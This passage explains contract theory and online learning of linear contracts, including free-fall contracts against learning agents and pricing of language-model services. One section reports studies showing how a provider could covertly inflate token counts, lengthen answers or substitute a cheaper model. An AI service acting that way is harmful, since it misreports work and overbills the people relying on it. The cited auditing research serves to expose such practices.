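With a million rounds, δ is about 0.024, which gives a grid of about 42 shares. In the three-action example, the grid doesn't include 0.25 or 0.50, and the next shares above them, 0.264 and 0.504, earn the principal 2.94 and 2.98 instead of 3. The bound on her regret is about 48,000, which averages nearly 5% of the highest possible reward per round.

A fixed grid wastes tries if the curve is smooth. On the curve α(1 − α), missing the best share by δ lowers the principal's utility by only δ², so with a step of 0.1 she never loses more than 0.0025 per round. The method's grid is designed for the worst curve because the curve's shape isn't known in advance.

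For that worst curve, no method can achieve regret below order T^(2/3). Zhu and colleagues prove this with a single type of agent who has many actions. In their construction, all the breakpoints give the principal nearly the same utility, but one is better by an amount of order δ. Identifying it takes about 1/δ² tries at each of about 1/δ breakpoints, or 1/δ³ rounds. With T rounds, she therefore cannot detect differences much smaller than T^(−1/3), and she loses about that much in most rounds. Earlier proofs used many types with one task each, so either many types or many actions can make the curve this hard to learn.

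### Why other contracts are so much harder to learn

Zhu and colleagues show that learning the best general contract for m outcomes incurs regret of at least order T^(1−1/(m+2)). With ten outcomes and a million rounds, this is about 316,000, nearly a third of the most the principal could earn. Reducing her average loss per round to 0.1 would take on the order of a trillion rounds, compared with about a thousand for a fixed share.

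Dütting and colleagues, in their introduction to the subject, trace the difference to the shape of the principal's utility. She can always safely raise a fixed share slightly. She can also safely change a general contract by moving all the payments part of the way towards the rewards, but if she strays from that direction, the agent may switch to an action that is much worse for her. Narrow cones that each point in a safe direction can cover all the possible contracts, but the number of cones grows exponentially with the number of outcomes. Linear contracts all lie on one line, from paying nothing to paying out the whole reward, and raising the share moves her along it in the safe direction, so a single row of points covers them all.

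The impossibility result uses an agent whose number of actions also grows exponentially with the number of outcomes. Later work found faster methods for agents with few actions, but this leaves open whether having few actions also makes a fixed share easier to learn.

### Looking for the jumps

Bacchiocchi and colleagues answer this question. If the agent has three or four actions, only three or four shares could be the best, so testing 42 evenly spaced ones is wasteful. But the principal doesn't know where the jumps are, and small jumps are very hard to detect in noisy results. An earlier method for a seller setting prices, a problem with the same structure, searched for every jump, and its regret grew when some were small.

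The new method compares average rewards, which form a rising step function. It starts with a threshold of 1/2 and ignores small jumps until they matter.

1. The principal offers the shares at both ends of an interval many times each, to estimate the average reward at each end. On the first pass, the interval is the whole range from 0 to 1.
2. If the two estimates differ by less than the threshold, she leaves the interval alone. Otherwise it contains a jump, or several that add up to one, and she cuts it in half and does the same with both halves. She stops cutting when an interval is no longer than 1/T.
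3. She works out the highest utility among the shares she has tried. She then discards every share whose estimated utility falls short of this by more than twice the threshold (plus a tiny allowance).
4. She halves the threshold and repeats the process with the shares that remain, with four times as many tries at each point.

In the three-action example, dividing the rewards by 7 gives average rewards of 0, 0.57 and 0.86, and the best utility is 0.43. The first pass finds the jump at 1/4 by repeated bisection. It overlooks the jump at 1/2, where the average reward rises by only 0.29, and the second pass finds that one. If her estimates were exact, she would keep these shares after each pass:

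| Threshold | Shares she keeps |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | All |
| 1/4 | All |
| 1/8 | 0.25 to 0.79 |
| 1/16 | 0.25 to 0.47 and 0.50 to 0.65 |
| 1/32 | 0.25 to 0.36 and 0.50 to 0.57 |

The remaining shares approach the two peaks from the right, because offering slightly too much loses the principal less than offering slightly too little. She may miss a jump smaller than the threshold for a while, but this lowers her utility by at most a small multiple of the threshold per round.

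With a threshold of Δ, the principal needs on the order of 1/Δ² tries at each point. Each try adds at most a constant multiple of Δ to her regret, because she has already discarded anything worse, so each point adds about 1/Δ. Ignoring logarithms, a pass over about n points takes n/Δ² rounds and adds n/Δ to her regret. She reaches the last round, T, when Δ is about √(n/T), and her regret by then is of order √(nT).

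No method can improve on that order for n between 3 and T^(1/3). Bacchiocchi and colleagues prove this with another set of nearly equal peaks, but this time there are only n of them. Here is how the two orders compare over a million rounds:

| Number of actions n | Looking for jumps, √(nT) | Even grid, T^(2/3) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| 25 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
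| 400 | 20,000 | 10,000 |

The advantage grows with the number of rounds. Over a billion rounds with four actions, the figure is about 63,000, compared with about 1,000,000 for the grid. With more than T^(1/3) actions, the grid is the better choice.

With K types of agent, the regret depends on the number of pieces instead of the number of actions, and is of order √(nKT). Four actions and 25 types are as hard as 100 actions with one type, and in that case looking for the jumps does no better than the grid over a million rounds. If costs vary continuously across agents, there are infinitely many pieces and only the grid's guarantee still holds.

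### What "order" hides

The figures in the table leave out constants and logarithms, which are large here. One term in Bacchiocchi and colleagues' proof is 8√(nT)(log₂ T)². With four actions and a million rounds, this term is about 6.4 million, although the principal cannot lose more than one million. With four actions, the term alone exceeds T until T reaches about 140 million.

The proof is loose, and the method itself is also slow to start. If the principal follows it exactly on the three-action example with a million rounds, the first pass takes about 74,000 rounds and the second about 409,000, and neither discards any shares. She could first discard shares in the third pass, but it needs another 1.1 million rounds, so she runs out of rounds partway through. By the end of the second pass she has already lost about 105,000, mostly by offering shares below 1/4 that get no work out of the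 agent. This is more than twice Zhu and colleagues' bound for the grid over the whole million rounds.

The method needs so many tries because its margins must almost certainly hold for all estimates at once. A version with tighter margins would probably do much better, but neither the order of the regret nor the proof shows by how much. A principal who has a few thousand rounds and knows nothing about the agent's actions should probably use a coarse grid.

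### When the principal sees more than one noisy result

Noise causes most of the regret. Suppose that after each round the principal saw her expected utility at the share she offered, instead of one random result, roughly as a platform does when it sets one commission for a very large number of sellers each month. Bacchiocchi and colleagues report that the regret then falls to order log log T, a result from the paper on one-sided Lipschitz functions. For a million rounds, log log T is about 4.3 in base 2.

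The simplest case shows how regret can grow so slowly. One agent can do one task worth 1, at a cost the principal doesn't know. Suppose she has narrowed his cost to an interval of width w. She starts at the top and lowers her offer in steps of w² until he refuses. There are at most 1/w steps, and she loses at most w on each one he accepts, so she loses at most 1 on all of them together. She loses at most 1 more when he refuses, and the interval then has width w². She therefore loses at most 2 per stage, and five stages narrow the width from 1/2 to 1/4, 1/16, 1/256, 1/65,536 and then less than a billionth, which is enough for a million rounds.

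She may also have information about past agents. *The Pseudo-Dimension of Contracts* (Dütting, Feldman and colleagues, 2024) assumes that she has a sample of them and knows each one's complete type, meaning all his costs and probabilities, not just the results he produced. She then offers the share that would have earned her the most from the sample. If the sample is too small, this share may suit those agents' peculiarities and do badly with the next agent.

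How many past agents the principal needs to learn from depends on how flexible the set of possible contracts is, which statisticians measure by its pseudo-dimension. Suppose she sets a target utility for each past agent in a group, and for every possible subgroup there is a share at which she meets her targets with exactly those agents and misses them with all the others. The pseudo-dimension is the size of the largest group for which such targets exist.

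For shares it is small. Suppose there are N agents with at most k breakpoints each. Between breakpoints, the principal's utility from an agent is a falling line, which crosses his target at most once. As she raises the share from 0 to 1, the subgroup that meets its targets can therefore change only at the N × k breakpoints and at no more than N × (k + 1) crossings. That gives at most N(2k + 1) + 1 different subgroups, while a group of N agents has 2^N. The number 2^N soon becomes too large, so N can only be about the logarithm of k:

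| Breakpoints per agent | Pseudo-dimension is at most |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 14 |
| About a billion | 36 |

The last row covers the earlier agent with thirty tasks and diminishing returns. To come within ε of the best share with a failure probability of p, the principal needs a sample of order

(1/ε²) × (pseudo-dimension + ln(1/p))

For p = 5%, going from two breakpoints to a billion multiplies the amount of data the principal needs by about 5.6. So the number of breakpoints has little effect on how much data she needs, though it can make the best share very slow to compute. (The paper's introduction describes the growth as polynomial in the number of breakpoints, but its theorem shows logarithmic growth.)

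If the principal considers only the 101 shares from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, the number of past agents she needs no longer depends on how many actions the agents have. A standard calculation shows that about 41,500 agents are enough to estimate her average utility at every one of these shares to within 0.01, with 95% confidence. The share that does best in the sample then gives her an average utility within 0.03 of that of the best share overall.

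A principal who can sample agents' whole types can also learn general contracts. Dütting and colleagues show that if no payment exceeds 1, the number of past agents she needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of outcomes, not exponentially. If payments can be arbitrarily large, no finite sample is enough. If she instead learns each agent's type after his round, and payments are at most 1, her regret is of order √(mT) for m outcomes and T rounds. With ten outcomes and a million rounds, that is about 3,200, compared with at least 316,000 when she sees only outcomes. Most of the difficulty therefore lies in learning what each hidden action does, rather than what kinds of agents there are.

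## An agent who goes by past payments instead of the current contract

A principal who tries out different shares gets useful results only if the agent responds to each new share at once. Some agents can't, because they don't know exactly how their pay depends on their effort. An intern or a new team member finds out gradually, by seeing which efforts are rewarded. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) studies a principal who deals with such an agent over many rounds. The agent learns from past payments, and the principal knows how he learns and can change the share in any round.

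### The average share

Suppose the agent keeps a score for each action, which is the total he would have earned so far, after costs, by taking that action in every round. After t rounds the score is

t × (ᾱR − c)

where ᾱ is the average share over those rounds. The action with the highest score is therefore his best response to the average past share, whatever today's share is.

Computer scientists call a learner mean-based if he rarely chooses an action whose score is far behind the highest. Over T rounds, he chooses an action with probability at most γ if its score is more than γT behind the highest, where γ shrinks to zero as T grows. One mean-based method is exponential weights, in which the probability of an action grows exponentially with its score. Other mean-based methods are designed for an agent who sees only what his chosen action earned, so he has to try the others occasionally.

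Common methods of this kind also give the agent low regret, meaning that over many rounds he earns on average almost as much as the best single action would have earned from the same payments. If the principal never changes the share, the average share equals the current one, so he settles on his ordinary best response. In the three-action example, where moderate effort brings in 4 at a cost of 1 and high effort brings in 6 at a cost of 2, she can therefore still get close to 3 a round.

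### Dropping the share to zero

She can also do better. Suppose the relationship lasts 1,000 rounds, and she offers a share of 1/2 for the first 500 and nothing after that. (The share has to be slightly above 1/2 to put high effort ahead, but the figures ignore the difference.)

| Rounds so far | Average share | Score of moderate effort | Score of high effort | Principal's average so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
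| 500 | 0.50 | 500 | 500 | 3.00 |
| 600 | 0.42 | 400 | 300 | 3.17 |
| 750 | 0.33 | 250 | 0 | 3.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0 | −500 | 3.50 |

After the drop, each round lowers the score of moderate effort by 1 and the score of high effort by 2, so the agent switches to moderate effort. The score of doing nothing is always 0, and the score of moderate effort stays above that until the last round, so the agent works unpaid for 500 rounds. The principal gets 3 a round in the first half and 4 in the second, an average of 3.5. The agent earns 500 in the first half and loses it all in the second.

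The order of the shares matters. If the principal offers nothing for 500 rounds and then a share of 1/2, the average share reaches 1/4 only at the end, so the agent never works and she gets nothing.

If she drops the share after a fraction λ of the rounds, she averages 7λ for λ up to 1/2 and 4 − λ from there on, so she does best at λ = 1/2, where she averages 3.5. Dropping it one percentage point earlier gives her 3.43, because the agent stops working before the end, and dropping it one point later gives her 3.49. As with a fixed share, it is safer to be slightly too generous.

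### Why a sudden drop is best

Guruganesh and colleagues prove that if the principal uses only linear contracts, no sequence of shares earns her more in the long run than a fixed share followed by a drop to zero. They call this a free-fall contract. The proof improves any other sequence step by step:

1. The average share moves gradually, so the agent passes through his actions in order and cannot skip one.
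2. While he stays on one action, only the total payment matters, so the principal can replace the shares in that stretch with their average.
3. If the average share sits at a breakpoint, a tiny increase gets her the more productive of the two actions. With steps 1 and 2, this leaves only sequences in which his actions become less productive over time.
4. Suppose she still pays something on the way down. She can split that stretch into a part at the breakpoint above it and a part at zero. In the first part, a tiny increase moves him back up to the more productive action. Repeating this leaves only the opening stretch with any pay.

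In the example, she could cut the share to 0.1 instead of zero. The average share would fall more slowly, so she could make the cut after 37.5% of the rounds and still have him working at the end, but she would average only 3.375.

The best free-fall contract starts at one breakpoint and lets the average share end at the same one or a lower one, so the principal only has to compare pairs of breakpoints. Planning against a learner is much harder in general. In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) study games between a mean-based learner and an opponent who knows his rule. They prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm always finds a plan within a certain fixed loss per round of the best one. The principal with a linear contract avoids this difficulty because a single number, the average share, determines what the agent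 does.

When a project can only succeed or fail, and failure is worth nothing, a fixed share is the best one-round contract of any kind. Guruganesh and colleagues give an example in which that contract earns the principal 1/3 a round and a free-fall contract earns 5/12. In the three-action example, the best one-round contract, which pays 3 for a reward of 7, also earns her 3.5. But if she offers it for two-thirds of the rounds and then pays nothing, the agent switches to moderate effort and she averages 3.67.

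A sudden drop is still best whenever the principal can only scale one contract up and down, whatever its form. It may not be best if she can change the payments for different outcomes independently. Guruganesh and colleagues found an example with four actions and four outcomes in which the best free-fall contract earns at most 0.753 a round and another sequence earns at least 0.764. Nobody knows an efficient way to find the best sequence in that case.

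### Both sides can gain

The agent always takes the action with the highest score and switches actions only when two scores are equal. His average utility over the whole relationship is therefore the height of his upper envelope at the final average share. At a share of 1/4, this utility is 0.

The drop hurts the agent if the principal would otherwise have offered a fixed share of 1/2, which would have given him 1 a round, but not if she would have offered 1/4, which would have given him nothing. If high effort cost 2.1 instead of 2, she would choose a fixed share of 1/4. A free-fall contract starting at the upper breakpoint, 0.55, would then raise her average from 3 to 3.41 without leaving him worse off. The extra welfare comes from rounds of high effort that she would not have found worth paying for under a fixed share.

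The agent can even end up better off than under the principal's best fixed share. In the equal-revenue case with certain rewards of 1, 10 and 100, the breakpoints are 0.9 and 0.99, and each earns her 1. If the free action brings in slightly more than 1, her best fixed share is zero, and the agent gets nothing. If she instead offers 0.99 for about 91% of the rounds and then zero, she gets 1 a round at first and 10 a round afterwards, about 1.82 on average. The average share ends at about 0.9, which gives him about 0.9 a round after the cost of his actions.

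Guruganesh and colleagues show that with n actions, the principal can gain a factor of order n in such cases, and the agent a factor of order log n. The result still holds if the rewards change slightly. In auctions, by contrast, a seller who knows that a buyer is mean-based can take everything the buyer would have gained.

### Not knowing when the relationship will end

The principal needs to know the number of rounds to time the drop. In the example, if the relationship continues past round 1,000 and she still pays nothing, the agent stops working, and her average is back to 3 by round 1,167. If she instead goes back to a share of 1/4 at round 1,000, he stays at moderate effort and she keeps her lead of 500, but the lead adds less to her average as the rounds go on. Her average is 3.25 after 2,000 rounds and 3.05 after 10,000.

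No scheme avoids this. The principal's total is the welfare produced so far minus the agent's total. At any average share, the welfare of the action he chooses is the sum of their utilities at that share, and hers is at most 3. Her lead per round over the best fixed share is therefore at most the amount by which his average utility has fallen below its own past average. To keep a constant lead, she would have to keep pushing his average utility down, which is impossible because it cannot fall below zero.

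In the example, his average utility starts at 1 at most. A lead of 10%, or 0.3 a round, uses up at least 0.3 of it every time the number of rounds grows by a factor of e, about 2.7. She therefore cannot guarantee that lead for every possible end date if the latest is more than about 28 times the earliest. For a lead of 5%, the limit is about 790 times the earliest. The lead can also become impossible at much smaller ratios. Guruganesh and colleagues also prove the converse: if a drop beats the best fixed share, she can guarantee some lead for any range of end dates, though possibly a tiny one.

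### Learners she cannot exploit

After the 1,000 rounds, the agent has no regret in the usual sense. Moderate effort in every round would also have given him 0, and high effort would have lost him 500. But he could have saved 500 by doing nothing in just the rounds where he chose moderate effort. Swap regret measures this loss by comparing what he earned with what he would have earned by replacing each action, in every round where he used it, with some other action.

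Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, explains how a mean-based learner differs in practice from one with no swap regret. A mean-based learner judges moderate effort by its past average, which includes the well-paid rounds. A learner with no swap regret starts a new record when he switches to moderate effort, sees that it now pays nothing, and soon stops. If the principal dropped the share halfway against this second learner, she would get about 1.5 a round, and no sequence of shares would earn her more than the best fixed share.

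With only two actions, low regret implies low swap regret. The firm therefore can't profit by stopping the commission of the salesperson who can visit customers or stay at his desk. He would go straight back to his desk, where he brings in 20 a week, less than the 30 the firm kept while it paid him commission. Dropping the commission helps the firm only if the agent has a productive action between his best-paid action and his free one.

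According to *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025), a low-regret learner is safe from this kind of manipulation exactly when he has no swap regret. Exponential weights belongs to a family of methods that are not Pareto-optimal, which means that some other method does better overall and no worse against any opponent. That other method may itself have swap regret, so an agent can still gain from learning naively, as in the equal-revenue case.

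Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, note that this protection can fail if the agent has private information, such as his type. It can also fail with several learners whose earnings depend on one another's choices, such as competing sellers on a marketplace. Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026), in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, show that the owner can sometimes manipulate such sellers jointly even if none of them has swap regret. Their methods for preventing this require computing a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no seller gains by deviating alone, in each round. They also show that, under a standard assumption about computation, no fast method can prevent such manipulation in every game.

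The principal can exploit the agent on this scale only when their interests partly coincide. In the example, the principal gains 0.5 a round however long the relationship lasts. If one side's gain is always the other's loss, the total gain cannot exceed the learner's regret. *No Coin Left Behind* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) shows that an opponent can extract an amount of that order. For a well-tuned learner, this amount grows like the square root of the number of rounds. Over a million rounds, it is on the order of 1,000, compared with 500,000 for the principal in the example.

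It is less clear how many people learn this way. Hartline cites experiments in which a model of low-regret bidders predicted people's behavior better than classical models did, and similar findings for online advertising. But exploitable and unexploitable learners can both have low regret, so this evidence doesn't show which kind people are. A salesperson who reads that his commission is now zero is unlikely to keep visiting customers for months. The model of an agent who goes by past payments fits better where the agent never sees the rule, as with a credit score or an informal judgment by colleagues.

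### Agents who are only roughly right

Even a fixed share is risky against a learner if it is exactly at a breakpoint. At a share of 1/4, the agent can do nothing in every round and have no regret.

Suppose the principal offers 1/4 + ε instead. Each idle round then costs the agent 4ε, so if his average regret is at most r, he can be idle in at most a fraction r/(4ε) of the rounds. A larger ε lowers this limit, but the extra share costs the principal 4ε a round. Her loss is smallest when ε is about 0.43√r, where it is about 3.5√r.

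| Agent's average regret r | Share to offer | She gets at least | Most she can get if r is his swap regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.293 | 2.66 | 3.03 |
| 0.0001 | 0.254 | 2.97 | 3.0003 |

The last column uses the same reasoning in reverse. To earn more than 3, the principal needs high effort from the agent at an average share below 1/2. If she lowers that share by x, the agent loses 2x a round compared with moderate effort and she gains 6x, so she gains at most 3 for each unit of his swap regret.

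Lin and Chen prove both patterns for general principal-agent problems in which the agent has no private information. The principal can lose an amount proportional to the square root of the agent's average regret, but against a learner with low swap regret she can gain at most an amount proportional to his average swap regret. They explain that the rates differ because an average error of δ can consist of errors of size √δ made a fraction √δ of the time, and each of these errors can lose her the whole reward.

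Bacchiocchi and colleagues, whose agent may choose any action that pays him less than δ below his best, also find a limit on what the principal can guarantee herself. To be sure of earning anything, she must make doing nothing at least δ worse for the agent than his best action. He therefore gets at least δ, and she gets at most the highest welfare minus δ.

A cautious share, like the 0.275 in the earlier example, costs the principal little when δ is small. Bacchiocchi and colleagues prove that the best guarantee changes continuously with δ for contracts of every form. They also give a fast way to compute the best cautious contract. For each pair of actions that could be the agent's best response and the near-best action that would hurt the principal most, it solves n + 1 linear programs. The corresponding problem in general games where one side commits first is NP-hard, even to approximate.

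## A language-model service that hides which model it runs

A hospital might pay an outside company to summarize its medical records with a language model, a program that generates text in short pieces called tokens. The hospital can read the summary, but it cannot see which model wrote it or how many tokens the work needed. Larger models usually write better summaries but cost more per token to run. Using more tokens also tends to improve the result, because many models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The company that runs the model (the provider) pays for both the larger model and the extra tokens, so it is the agent, and its choice of model and token budget is the hidden action. The hospital is the principal.

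### What the usual prices reward

Most buyers pay either per token or through a flat subscription. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, argue that per-token pricing rewards wordy answers, while a subscription rewards a provider for lowering quality to cut costs.

A price per token also rewards a provider for substituting a cheaper model. Suppose the provider charges 0.03 per token for a model that costs 0.02 per token to run, and earns 0.01 per token. If it secretly runs a smaller model that costs 0.005 per token, it earns 0.025 per token. With either model, it earns more when the answer is longer.

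The provider also counts the tokens. In an example from *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025), a model answers "Tangier, Morocco" in four tokens, and the provider bills for seven by claiming that the model split the words into smaller pieces. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) tested five ways a provider could covertly lengthen answers. All five raised the bill substantially and left the answers about as useful as before. These papers show what a dishonest provider could do, but they are not evidence that any particular provider does it.

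Even with an honest provider, a buyer cannot easily tell whether she needed the tokens she paid for. Many services let her choose how much effort the model should spend on reasoning. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on four benchmarks at each of their effort settings. On tasks that a model solved at every setting, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. On one set of programming tasks, the average cost per task for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from $0.27 to $1.24, although the cheapest setting had solved them all.

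Turning reasoning off did not reliably save money either. On one benchmark, the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna made 21.5 calls per task with reasoning off, compared with 5.4 at its low setting, and cost 4.6 times as much. More effort did not always help. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 command-line tasks at its high setting and 73 at the next one up, though each task ran only once per setting, so the drop could be chance. The best policy that Sun and colleagues tried started at the lowest setting and moved up only after an answer failed a check. It solved at least as many tasks as the top setting for every model and benchmark.

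Buyers don't always choose the model's effort level. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen cite a drop in the performance of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, on complex tasks. Its creator, Boris Cherny, traced the drop to two design changes that let the model set its own thinking time and moved the default effort setting to a middle level. The changes were meant to save tokens and time, but Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen point out that the changes also raised the provider's profit. This is consistent with flat subscriptions, under which customers pay the same for fewer tokens.

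### A provider that chooses a model and a token budget

If the buyer can check answers, she can pay for correct ones instead of tokens. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, study a buyer who pays a fixed share α of the value of the answers. Quality q is the percentage of questions that the provider answers correctly. Each percentage point is worth 1 to the buyer, and checking is free. The provider receives αq and pays c for every token. If it allows a model x tokens per question, quality is

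q = M(1 − e^(−kx))

M is the accuracy the model approaches with unlimited tokens, and k measures how quickly it does so. Each extra token raises accuracy less than the one before.

The provider's best token budget for a given model follows in a few steps:

1. One more token raises the provider's payment by αMke^(−kx) and costs c. It keeps adding tokens until the two are equal.
2. Write τ for c/(Mk). Step 1 then gives e^(−kx) = τ/α, so x = (1/k) ln(α/τ). At a share below τ, even the first token costs more than it earns, and the provider does nothing.
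3. Putting this back into the formula for quality gives q = M(1 − τ/α).
4. The buyer keeps (1 − α)M(1 − τ/α).

The buyer's utility from one model therefore rises smoothly to a single peak and then falls, as it did for the landlord whose tenant could vary his effort freely. The peak is at α = √τ, where her utility is M(1 − √τ)². A cheaper or faster model has a smaller τ, so she can get good output from it for a smaller share.

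Most models also need some tokens before they can give any answer at all. Sreenivas and Larson add a start-up requirement of b tokens, which costs the provider cb. This is a fixed cost, so it doesn't change step 1, and the provider simply adds b tokens to its budget. It does affect whether a model is worth running, because the provider's profit from a model is now

M[α − τ − τ ln(α/τ)] − cb

A provider choosing between two models runs whichever gives it the higher profit. Plotted against the provider's share, the profit from each model is a curve, like the tenant's, instead of a straight line. If the larger model has the higher ceiling and the larger τ, the two curves cross at most once over the shares where both models are worth running, so the provider switches from the smaller model to the larger at no more than one share.

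### Two Llama models on mathematics problems

Sreenivas and Larson fitted these curves to small models that anyone can download. One pair was two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, with about 1 billion and 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Both answered 2,962 medium-difficulty questions from MATH, a benchmark of math problems.

| | Llama 1B | Llama 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling M | 50 | 82 |
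| Speed k | 0.00529 | 0.00473 |
| Start-up tokens b | 134 | 177 |
| Cost per token c | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| τ = c/(Mk) | 0.019 | 0.052 |

The predicted switch is at a share of 0.367. Solving for it with the rounded figures in the table gives 0.363, which is close enough. The formulas then give these results:

| Share α | Model | Tokens per question | Correct answers | Provider's profit | Buyer gets |
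|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | None | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.06 | 1B | 352 | 34% | 0.3 | 32.2 |
| 0.137 | 1B | 508 | 43% | 3.4 | 37.2 |
| 0.25 | 1B | 622 | 46% | 8.4 | 34.7 |
| 0.36 | 1B | 691 | 47% | 13.6 | 30.3 |
| 0.367 | 3B | 592 | 70% | 14.0 | 44.6 |
| 0.50 | 3B | 657 | 74% | 23.6 | 36.8 |

The buyer's utility first jumps at a share of about 0.05, where the provider can just cover the small model's start-up cost. It climbs to 37.2 at a share of 0.137, then declines because she gives away more of the reward for answers that hardly improve. At the share where the provider switches models, her utility jumps from about 30 to about 45, then falls to 0 as the share rises further. Her best share is therefore the switching point.

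With the large model, the buyer's utility also rises and then falls, peaking at 49.0 at a share of 0.227. The buyer can't reach that peak, because at 0.227 the provider earns 7.4 with the small model and only 4.6 with the large one. The provider switches to the large model only at a higher share, where the buyer's utility is already falling. This is largely because of the start-up tokens, which cost the provider 3.54 per question with the large model and 0.67 with the small one. Without them, the provider would switch at about 0.223, and the buyer could get almost all of the 49.0.

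The number of tokens would be a poor measure of the provider's effort here. When the provider switches models, it uses about 100 fewer tokens per question because each token costs four times as much, yet the proportion of correct answers rises from 47% to 70%.

Sreenivas and Larson then tested whether a provider that doesn't know the formulas would behave this way. The provider was a bandit algorithm in the upper confidence bound family. In each of 2,000 rounds it received a random share, chose a model and one of 21 token budgets, and saw how many of 16 questions the model answered correctly. Afterwards they tested it at 50 evenly spaced shares. It switched to the large model at a share of 0.409, one or two grid steps later than predicted.

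Because of that small delay, this provider would still run the small model if the buyer offered the predicted 0.367, and she would get about 30 instead of 45. If she offered 0.409 to a provider that switches at 0.367, she would still get 42.4. As in the three-action example, offering slightly too much is much safer than offering slightly too little.

The buyer can also find a good share by trial. A second bandit program, which chose among 21 shares for 3,000 rounds, ended close to the predicted best share. The provider had already finished learning, which made the program's task easier.

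### Other pairings

The larger model in a pairing isn't always worth paying for. The table gives the predicted and learned switching shares for the four pairings on MATH in which the provider switches. The values in the last two columns come from applying the formulas above to the fitted values.

| Pairing | Predicted switch | Learned switch | Buyer's best with the smaller model | Buyer gets at the predicted switch |
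|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B and 3B | 0.367 | 0.409 | 37.2 | 44.6 |
| Llama 1B and Gemma 4 E4B | 0.419 | 0.388 | 37.2 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 4 E2B and E4B | 0.255 | 0.286 | 54.6 | 54.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 1.5B and 7B | 0.731 | 0.817 | 38.1 | 21.0 |

With the two DeepSeek models, the buyer does best by offering about 29% of the reward and accepting the smaller model. The larger model would answer more questions correctly and produce more welfare, but its advantage is modest, so the provider would need 73% of the reward to switch to it. The two Gemma models have almost the same ceiling, 84 and 85, and paying for the larger makes little difference to the buyer.

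In two other pairings on MATH, the provider never switches models. DeepSeek 1.5B has a much higher ceiling than Llama 1B, but it needs 982 start-up tokens instead of 134. The formulas would put the switch at 1.331, more than the whole reward, so the provider always runs Llama. Between DeepSeek 1.5B and Gemma E4B, the provider always runs Gemma, even though each Gemma token costs 1.5 times as much, because Gemma has the higher ceiling, reaches it faster and needs fewer start-up tokens. The bandit program learned the right choice in both.

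On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects, six pairings have a switch and two do not. The learned switches differed from the predictions by 0.001 to 0.072.

These results support the shape of the buyer's curve better than any particular number on it. All the models are small, with at most a few billion parameters, and commercial services run much larger ones. Sreenivas and Larson also chose the token costs themselves, setting the cheaper model's cost to 0.005 in every pairing and, in most pairings, setting the other cost so that a switch would occur. The shares at which providers switch are therefore not evidence about market prices. The bandit program was also given α and ln α as inputs, the two terms in which the theoretical profit varies. A version without this advantage showed similar trends but took longer to learn.

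The theory also assumes that the provider knows what a correct answer is worth to the buyer, and that the buyer checks every answer for free. A fixed checking cost would lower her utility by the same amount at every share, so the best share would not change, but she might no longer want to offer a contract.

### Do language models work harder for pay?

The provider here is a company that wants profit. Researchers sometimes treat the language model itself as the agent. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen do so, and acknowledge that this partly conflates AI agents with the companies that provide them. A company will respond to payment because it can spend the money. Several experiments in 2026 examined whether a language model also responds to payment.

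The simplest approach is to offer the model money. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers, decoding letters and counting the zeros in a table. Each model did each task 20 times under every version of the instructions. One version promised $0.50 for each correct answer, and another stated that there was no payment.

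The models got 68.6% right with the promise and 68.1% without it. Telling them to behave like human participants made no difference either. With 3,680 answers per version, an effect of more than about two percentage points would probably have shown up.

Some language models now adjust how long they reason, and Sun and colleagues found that agents on higher reasoning settings checked their own work more. Belotti and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that a language model has no effort to adjust because the wording of the request doesn't change the computation. Their experiment was also poorly suited to detecting a change in effort. It fixed the reasoning setting at high for models that had one, capped each answer at 2,048 tokens, and compared accuracy rather than the tokens spent. No model received what it was promised, either.

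Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, compared such promises with a change in the resources a model gets. Two language models worked on 60 office tasks with checkable answers, such as finding a free slot in several calendars, under four conditions, for a total of 240 runs.

| Instructions | Basic resources | More resources |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 90.0% | 100% |
| Bonus and continued employment depend on success | 86.7% | 100% |

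The bonus wording had no detectable effect. With basic resources, there were two fewer successes out of 60 under the bonus wording, a difference that chance easily explains (p = 0.62). Additional resources helped under both the neutral wording (p = 0.032) and the bonus wording (p = 0.008). They were a stronger model and a larger reasoning budget for the more valuable tasks, and a check with one retry for every task, so we can't tell from the experiment which of these mattered. They also made the service 4.8 times as expensive under neutral wording, if the stronger model's tokens cost four times as much.

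The whole improvement came from the 15 calendar tasks, because the models already solved all the others. Su sees the result as support for rewarding agents with resources instead of words. But the experimenter chose those resources, and the models had no costly action to take or refuse, so the result is better evidence about the effect of extra computation than about incentives.

A model can only reveal how it trades cost against reward if it has a choice between them. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, built a game around such a choice. A model can answer an easy question for a sure 0.35 points, or give that up and pay a fee to discover a hidden danger in a teammate's problem. In one version the teammate follows a script, so that the team succeeds if the model pays and fails if it doesn't. Success is worth 1 point in total, of which the model receives a share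 α. Paying costs it 0.35 plus the fee and adds 1 to the team's reward, so the breakpoint is at

α = 0.35 + fee

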